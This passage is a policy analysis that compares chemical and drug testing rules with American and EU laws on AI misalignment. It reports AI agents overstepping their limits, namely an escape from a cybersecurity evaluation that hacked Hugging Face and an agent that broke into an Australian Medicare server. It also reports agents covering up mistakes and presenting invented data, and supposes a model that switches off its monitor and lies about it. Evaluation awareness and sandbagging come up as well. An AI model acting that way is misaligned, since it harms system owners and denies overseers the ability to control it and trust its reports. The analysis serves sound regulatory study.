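- October 2024: EPA makes the cancellation final.

The thyroid study arrived six years and seven months late. From its due date to the emergency order, eight years and seven months passed:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Study due to EPA's notice of intent to suspend | 6 years 3 months |
| Notice to delivery of the study | 4 months |
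| Delivery to the emergency order | 2 years |

EPA found from the study that fetal rats had abnormal thyroid hormone levels when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no thyroid harm even at 10 milligrams. EPA estimated that some workers who mixed or sprayed the product could receive up to 2.42 milligrams, more than twice the dose that had affected the fetuses. In people, disturbed thyroid hormones before birth can lead to low birth weight, a lower IQ and poor motor skills. A pregnant worker would notice nothing, and a doctor who later examined her child would be unlikely to suspect a pesticide.

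Protective equipment did not eliminate the risk. The label allowed workers to return to a treated field after 12 hours, but EPA calculated that residues could still be a concern after 40 days. Spray drifting more than 300 feet from a field could also put bystanders at risk.

To issue an emergency order, EPA had to conclude that serious harm was likely during the roughly four months a suspension hearing would take. It also had to weigh the costs. Some growers of vegetables such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20 percent of their gross revenue, but the effect on consumers would be small. AMVAC pointed to its voluntary halt in sales. EPA replied that it could not enforce the halt and that farmers could still legally use the stocks they held. The order banned both sale and use, and was the first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years, as EPA (2024) noted.

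The threat of suspension probably hastened the study, which AMVAC submitted four months after the notice. It cannot have been the only cause, since AMVAC had reported on the preliminary doses a year earlier and could hardly have planned and finished the experiment in four months. But EPA made the threat only when the study was more than six years overdue, and could have done so much sooner. If AMVAC had submitted the study on time and EPA had still taken two years to act on it, DCPA would have left the market around January 2018.

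In November 2023 EPA had to lift its suspension over missing data and let AMVAC resume making the concentrated product because the paperwork was in order. The agency's own assessment had identified the danger to fetuses six months earlier. A sanction for missing evidence ends once the company submits the evidence, even if the evidence is alarming, so the agency needs a separate power to act on it.

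### Money, reputation or the right to sell

| Sanction | What the company can lose | Known use over late or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA fine | Up to $49,772 a day per violation | Settlements with DuPont and with companies in the audit program |
| FDA fine | Up to $15.1 million per proceeding | None known |
| Misbranding | Lawful sale of the drug | Letters to Merck and Perrigo, but no known halt in sales |
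| Letter about a pediatric study | Reputation | 207 on FDA's list |
| Withdrawal of accelerated approval | Sale for the approved use | Several after failed trials, but none known solely over an unfinished one |
| Suspension over a data call-in | Sale until the data arrive | DCPA, August to November 2023 |

Suppose a drug earns its maker $200 million a year in profit, and an overdue study has a one-in-four chance of producing a warning that would halve that profit. Each year of delay is worth, on average, 0.25 × $100 million = $25 million to the company. Even if FDA were certain to impose its maximum fine of $15.1 million, the company would still gain by waiting. With a 1 percent chance of that fine, the expected penalty is about $150,000.

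A year's suspension would cost the same company $200 million, so the risk of suspension would outweigh the gain from delay if the company put the chance above one in eight. Taking away the right to sell is therefore the strongest sanction on paper, but the company knows that the agency will hesitate to use it. EPA could suspend DCPA without much harm to the public because most growers had other ways to control weeds. FDA could not easily do the same with midodrine because patients feared fainting without it.

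Such a threat is more believable when the suspension is temporary and ends as soon as the company delivers. An agency can impose one more easily than a permanent withdrawal, and the company can end it by doing what the law already required. The threat is also more believable when the agency sets the condition before the product goes on sale. When FDA turned down odronextamab because too few patients had enrolled, no existing customers lost a treatment they were buying, and each month of delay cost Regeneron sales. But a refusal also keeps a possibly useful drug from new patients, so it works best when the company can meet the condition quickly.

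## What AI law now requires on misalignment

By December 2026 three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the dangers of the most capable AI models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Most of these rules require developers to publish their safety plans and report certain accidents. Only the European rules come close to requiring tests for misalignment, and they mainly cover models that companies offer on the European market.

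- **European Union:** the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- **California:** Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.
- **White House:** President Trump and the companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026.
- **New York:** the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.
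- **Illinois:** Senate Bill 315 takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties on safety plans and audits start a year later.

In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), named New York and Illinois as the states that had followed California. That list of American states was probably complete at the time.

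The state laws cover few companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### Must a developer look for misalignment?

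SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

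The framework has to cover ten subjects. The one closest to misalignment is risk from the developer's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms." The act does not prescribe a test, but a developer must do what it promised, whether that was to check every new model for deception before its engineers use it or only to hold an annual discussion among its managers.

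The developer chooses its commitments, as with a PMC, but must then keep them, as with a PMR. It can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is right, OpenAI is exposed to liability because it made a specific promise. A developer with a vaguer framework could have released the same models without breaking the act, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

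New York's law is similar. An earlier draft would have required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped this requirement from the final version.

Illinois kept them. Beginning in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the main conditions:

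- The audit examines the risks of the models and the measures against them.
- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.
- The state's emergency agency and its attorney general can obtain the full report on request.

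How much the audits will reveal about misalignment depends on how auditors read the first two conditions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them compliance audits. An auditor who takes that view could confirm that the developer ran the deception tests in its framework without asking whether the tests were adequate. One who reads "model risks" broadly might run additional tests. There is no agreed method for auditing a model for hidden aims, as there is for auditing a balance sheet, so the first auditors will largely set the standard themselves. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as a chemical company chooses and pays its laboratory.

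Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents outside verification as the main difference between Illinois and the other jurisdictions, which it describes as relying on developers' own reports. The contrast is fair for California, where the text of SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but does not require them to give third parties access or let the state inspect models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) likewise objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

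Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds.

The article does not mention misalignment, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission in 2025 as one way for providers to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes of loss of control. For each risk, signatories must run evaluations thorough enough to reveal what the model can do, and guard against the model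 deliberately underperforming. Suggested methods include simulations and "model organisms," which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behavior. Signatories must generally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. For signatories, the code amounts to a duty to test for misalignment. As under REACH, the duty applies automatically, in this case because the model is powerful and on the market. The market condition weakens the duty, because the act largely exempts research and development before release, and companies often use their newest models internally for months.

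The White House Accord is the only one of the American documents to use the word "alignment" for something a company must watch. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies agree to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems. Each company also promises to

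- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord is closest to the High Production Volume Challenge, but for that program EPA published the list of chemicals and the tests it wanted, so outsiders such as Denison could count what was missing.

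### What a developer must report

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The act recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
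- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

So a model that deceives its developer can be reportable even if it hurts nobody. But the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer gives its model a coding task and leaves it an apparent opportunity to switch off the software that monitors it. The model switches the software off and then denies doing so. If the developer set up the opportunity as a test, it does not have to report the result. If the same thing happens in ordinary work, the developer has to decide whether the episode makes a disaster on the scale defined in the act materially more likely, and it must send a report only if it concludes that it does.

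Under section 8(e) of TSCA, by contrast, a company that doses rats to look for tumors must report the tumors it finds. California's exclusion of deliberate tests has a reasonable purpose. Developers routinely test models for deception, and requiring a notice for every positive result might bring the state too many notices and discourage testing. But a careful developer that finds the problem in a planned test has no incident to report, so the state learns of misalignment mainly when tests have missed it.

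A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. American chemical law had the same gap when it asked makers of new chemicals for whatever test data they had. When they release a model, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they may black out material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

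The Illinois act likewise requires regular summaries of internal risk assessments, which go to the state's emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's incident rules copy California's clause on deception, including both of its limits. Illinois largely follows the other two states.

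#### Deadlines and readers

A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours, and the report goes to the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois also allows 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a company cannot delay it by continuing to investigate. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

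California's Office of Emergency Services has to review the incident reports it receives, a duty that EPA never had for section 8(e) notices. But the act sets no deadline for the review and does not require anyone to review the summaries of internal risk. Both the incident reports and the risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymized totals and summaries of incidents each year, beginning in January 2027.

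Employees can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or federal officials about a catastrophic danger or a violation. Section 8(e) can require employees who understand the evidence to report it themselves, whereas SB 53 only protects their right to do so and therefore depends on someone being willing to speak. Illinois also has whistleblower provisions, but New York left them out.

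Under the European act, a provider must report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code turns "undue delay" into days, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

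| Incident | Days to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The threshold for harm is much lower than California's, since a single death is enough, as is one serious breach, even if nobody is hurt. But deception that a developer catches before it causes damage is not a serious incident in Europe, and would appear only in the safety report that a signatory gives the AI Office on each model.

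The American threshold had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the act, regretted that the governor had vetoed his broader 2024 bill. The state's decision fits the text, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause could plausibly have required a report, but it covers deception of the developer, so breaking into another company's servers is not enough.

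### Orders and penalties

No American law lets an official choose a test for misalignment and order a developer to run it, as EPA can for a chemical. SB 53 contains no such power, and none appears in the published summaries of the New York and Illinois acts. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and enforce parts of it. The office can pursue a developer that breaks the act's rules, but it does not appear to be responsible for designing studies.

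The Commission has the nearest equivalent. Since August 2026 it has been able to

- demand documents and other information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
- require access to the model for that purpose, including its source code;
- ask a provider to take measures to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

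The Commission can therefore produce missing evidence itself instead of ordering the company to produce it. The company then has no chance to design a weak test, but the Commission needs officials or experts who can test a frontier model competently. The Commission might also use its power to ask for compliance measures, and so obtain an evaluation that a provider had skipped. The last power on the list resembles the one EPA used against DCPA, and no American AI law contains it.

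The fines differ just as much. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois modeled its law on these two, so its fines are probably similar. The European maximum is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that only just meets California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and that share shrinks as the developer grows, whereas the European maximum never falls below 3 percent. Only large developers can be fined under California's SB 53, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the act without risking a fine under it.

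California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older law when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that it took misalignment seriously and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

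The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegations are unproven, and the incidents range from successful attacks to agents that merely reached the internet during a test. If the numbers are right, about two-thirds of the incidents were not public, and the state learned of them by investigating.

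Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the maximum would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The injunction he seeks may matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to improve how it secures and monitors its tests. A lawsuit is a slow way to get such an order, and this one became available only after an attack.

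### The rules side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer look for misalignment? | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises | As its framework promises, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Signatories must, for models on the EU market | It has promised to monitor alignment |
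| By what method? | Its own choice | Its own choice | Its own choice; auditors follow accepted standards | State-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing | Its own choice |
| What must it report? | Critical safety incidents; summaries of any internal risk assessments | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal risk assessments | Serious incidents; a safety report on each model | Results of its controls and audits |
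| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency; attorney general (incidents) | The Commission's AI Office | Its own board committee |
| How fast must it report incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No deadline |
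| Can an official order a specific study? | No | No known power | No known power | Not expressly, but the Commission can evaluate the model itself | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably similar to New York's | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | None |

A company that lies about complying with the accord could still violate California's SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk.

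### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia with known dates can be used to test the reporting duties. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a government health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

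OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI conceded that its models "took actions we did not intend."

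The agent was doing the research it had been given, but by means its developer had not authorized, so this is a mild case of misalignment with a real victim. The table applies each set of rules as if it had been in force and covered the incident, and counts from August 12:

| Rules | Report required? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | August 27 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | August 15 |
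| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | August 15 or earlier |
| EU AI Act alone | Probably not | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 |
| White House Accord | No | None |

As in the Hugging Face case, the three state laws do not apply because nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and neither published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI. If investigators found that the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitoring, the deception clause might apply, but someone would still have to conclude that reading a few program files showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

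The code is the best candidate, because it applies even when no one is injured. A signatory could argue that a breach that exposed no patient records was not serious, that the agent ran on an internal model outside the European market, or that an attack on an Australian server poses no risk to Europe. OpenAI had signed the code, so these objections would matter in a real case.

Even a law that required a report might not have helped Australia much, because the reports go to regulators in California, New York, Illinois or the EU. SB 53 allows California officials to pass them to the federal government, but nobody has to notify the owner of the system that the agent entered. Services Australia needed the warning most, since the hole in its server remained open.

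The deadlines also cover only part of the delay. OpenAI took 29 days to send the email after documenting the breach, which is within the 30 days that section 8(e) allows a chemical company. But it had taken 54 days to find the breach, and none of the deadlines covers that time, because each starts when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it. EPA holds a chemical company to what a prudent firm would have known. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer that reviews its logs once a year could lawfully report a breach a year after it happened.

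Closer monitoring would shorten that interval. California's complaint alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, the company detected an agent's escape from a training environment within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Australia's government had no dedicated AI safety law to apply and plans to introduce one in 2027.

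## Drafting a duty to investigate misalignment

California could become the first American state to require tests for misalignment. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended baseline state safety standards for AI developers and independent testing while they train, build and deploy their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators could propose bills from December 7. Whoever drafts one will face the same choices that Congress, EPA and FDA faced over chemicals and drugs.

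### The trigger

EPA's history suggests that a duty to test should not depend on signs of danger. When the agency had to show a possible risk before requiring tests, it had the weakest case for testing chemicals that nobody had studied. The same rule could work even worse for AI, because most signs of misalignment come from developers' own tests and records. In September OpenAI shared six reports of misaligned behavior, in which agents covered up mistakes or presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. A regulator could easily base a finding of possible risk on those reports. But OpenAI would then have to pay for a study because it disclosed the incidents, while a competitor that kept similar incidents secret would not.

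An automatic trigger avoids this. European chemicals law uses tonnage, and an AI law could use the computing power used in training, which is already measured under the existing statutes. Computing power is a crude measure of danger too. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that further training, or new software around a model, can change its risks after the developer has finished it, so it is hard to define when a model counts as new and needs new tests. But testing too many models would be less of a burden than testing too many chemicals, because few companies train models this large and the tests use no animals.

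The trigger should apply when a developer starts to use a model internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, argues that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. The European duty mostly begins when a model goes on the market, which can be months after internal use begins.

A fixed set of tests covers only the dangers that lawmakers thought of, so officials also need the power to order further studies. The best precedent is EPA's need-based trigger. The statute could require the regulator to publish, with each order, the evidence it considered, why that evidence does not answer the question, and why a cheaper study would not answer it either. Publishing this would take staff time, but EPA lost the Vinyl Institute case largely because it had left its reasons in unpublished files.

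### Who designs and runs the study

Companies have less room to run a weak study when EPA chooses the test method than when FDA comments on their protocol. But an AI regulator would have no catalogue of accepted methods to choose from, so FDA's approach is more practical for now, provided that an outside expert reviews the plan before the study starts.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already done one such review, of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report makes claims and gives evidence for them. For instance, Anthropic claims that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals. METR set out the claims and the evidence it drew on in its review. A law could require every developer to make its case in this form and assign a reviewer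 to find the weakest step. The format suits a field without standard tests because a developer can combine several kinds of evidence. But the developer still chooses which claims to make, so the law or the order should list the questions the developer has to answer.

Developers also choose and pay their evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote a law on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes the main proposals for changing this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the problem to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea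 Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have urged developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

California's panel went further and suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to licensed auditors. Assignment is the stronger remedy because an evaluator that gets its next job from the state has less reason to please the developer. The drawbacks are that the developer might get a reviewer who knows less about its systems, and that it would have to share secrets with people it did not choose.

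### The deadline

Companies had fulfilled only 35 percent of FDA's 2018 postmarketing requirements six to seven years after the agency imposed them. A deadline that falls after a product goes on sale gives the company little reason to hurry. The main alternative is to require at least some results before the developer may use or sell the model. FDA can now similarly require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

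Critics say that such a wait would help China. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that every month counted, as reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By his figures, a 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of that lead if it delayed every American model by the full 90 days. The delay would be shorter if developers ran the study alongside their other pre-release work.

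The federal government has considered waits of this length. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given it access to certain models for 90 days before launch, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). President Trump postponed that order and in June signed one that asks for up to 30 days, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Both versions were voluntary.

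A drafter could combine the two approaches by requiring short basic tests before a model's first use and setting deadlines in days for longer studies. The regulator should judge lateness by the original date and still count a late study as late after it finishes, which FDA's labels do not do. If the regulator is slow to approve a plan, the developer's deadline should move back by the same number of days, as in EPA's orders.

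### What to report before the study ends

Section 8(e) covers preliminary results, whereas California's SB 53 exempts deception that a developer provokes in a planned test. The exemption avoids discouraging tests. Early results are also often wrong. For example, a model may appear to hide something only because the testers set up the task incorrectly.

A developer cannot drop a study that an official has ordered, so the law could sensibly require interim reports from ordered studies and keep a narrower rule for tests that a developer chooses to run. As under section 8(e), developers would not have to report results that only confirm what the regulator already knows.

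California's panel wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes sense when an agent is still loose on someone else's network. Testers need longer to check a surprising result, but the 30 days that chemical companies get is too long for a model that may handle thousands of tasks a day. About ten days seems reasonable.

The drafter also has to say when the period starts. If it starts only when an employee has the information, it doesn't cover the time taken to find that information, such as the 54 days OpenAI took to find its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. Requiring developers to search their records of agents' work at set intervals would limit such delays.

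### Who reads the reports

EPA let more than 3,000 notices pile up, so a law on AI misalignment should name an office to read the notices it receives, set a deadline for its reply and provide money for staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators can learn from FDA, recommends funding at least comparable to that of other safety regulators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has about 700 staff and a budget of around £90 million. The institute also favors mandatory fees from industry, which would have to pay for reading notices as well as issuing orders. California's panel proposed a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service.

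A legislature could instead rely on publicity, which let Denison show how far the High Production Volume Challenge had fallen behind. Full reports on frontier models will often contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish redacted versions while boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the whole report. The regulator could also publish how many reports it has received and how many it has not yet answered, which would reveal a backlog without disclosing secrets.

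The agencies have worked fastest when a company was waiting for the result. If a developer could not expand its use of a model until the office had answered its report, the developer would complain about delays, and the office would have a reason to answer on time. The office might also feel pressure to approve the expansion, so it should publish the reasons for its decisions.

### The consequence of default

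A temporary suspension, like the one EPA imposed over missing data on DCPA, is a better way to enforce the duty than fines, which have been too small. A law could stop a developer that misses a deadline from selling the model to new customers or giving it new permissions, while letting existing users keep the service.

California's panel would let state officials shut down a model in an emergency if its developer refuses to contain it. Officials would first have to judge the model dangerous, which they may be unable to do when the developer has not delivered the evidence. A law should therefore contain both this emergency power and a power to act when a developer fails to deliver evidence. It also needs a separate power to act on alarming results, as the DCPA case showed.

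A freeze on new customers would not protect anyone from a model that its developer uses internally, so a second stage should restrict what the model may do inside the company, for instance by requiring a person to approve its actions.

### No validated test

A toxicologist can test for liver damage using published methods and compare the results with decades of earlier ones. Carpenter and Ezell explain how much drug regulation depends on such knowledge. Regulators know most of what can go wrong with a medicine and can usually observe enough patients to estimate how often it does. Frontier AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers can try to provoke a model into misbehaving, but they tend to look for what they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis failed in the same way because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

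Developers have nonetheless made a practice of assessing alignment. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated whether the model could sabotage work, recognized tests, or engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. There is no agreed pass mark for any of these. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of Anthropic's evidence, objects that the company based its decision about how autonomously a model could work mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on impressions, because the formal tests no longer gave clear results.

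Toxicologists often check a method by dosing some animals with a substance known to be harmful. If the method misses the harm, they don't trust it when it finds no harm elsewhere. *AuditBench* (2026) similarly evaluates AI auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors. A technique that misses a known behavior cannot certify a model, but finding the behavior doesn't prove that it can, because misalignment that arises by accident in training may look different from behavior that researchers chose.

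Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the second level as a goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the top one could auditors rule out that the company had seriously deceived them. A company therefore could not obey an order to prove alignment, but the regulator can order it to do specified work and report the results honestly.

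### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a rat's liver exposed to a poison, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six openly available models recognise when they are being tested. Using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, they recorded how each model's internal activity differed when it was told it was talking to a real user rather than an evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test. It did so in every model, at one or more stages of processing. Given one prompt of each kind, the best measurement would pick out the test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

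The models seldom mentioned being tested. Each one answered 1,000 honesty questions three times, and another AI model judged whether the answers showed awareness of a test. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of answers showed no such awareness. The internal measurement was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test, as the correlation between the two stayed below 0.19. An auditor who only counts such remarks could therefore miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

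The measurement may partly reflect style, because test questions read differently from ordinary conversation. The result also does not establish that the models behaved better when they recognized a test. The models were fairly small, with at most 49 billion parameters.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. Fewer remarks would not be very reassuring. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer of them than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

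*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the difficulty. If a model's behavior depends on anything correlated with being tested, even the style of the prompts, no finite set of behavioral tests can settle whether the model is aligned in general or only when tested. This holds whether the dependence is an accident of training or serves the model's aims.

An order should therefore cover more than test answers. It can require records of how the model acted in ordinary work, details of its training and measurements of its internal activity. Those measurements come from interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, and might reveal what the answers leave out. But the method is immature. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, the measurement did worse than chance at some stages of processing, so regulators would have to validate such a tool before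 relying on it.

### Models that change faster than the studies

The last report on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate could arrive six years after EPA's order. Developers often replace their best models within months, so a study that long would describe a model that almost nobody still used. Even a quick audit can go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They would study slow-moving matters such as company governance at intervals, repeat reviews after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

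An order can also cover the developer's next model if that model is trained with largely the same methods. EPA does something similar when it tests one PFAS to represent a group. Both approaches carry the risk that similar products will behave differently. Covering the next model would at least prevent a developer from avoiding a study by retiring the current one.

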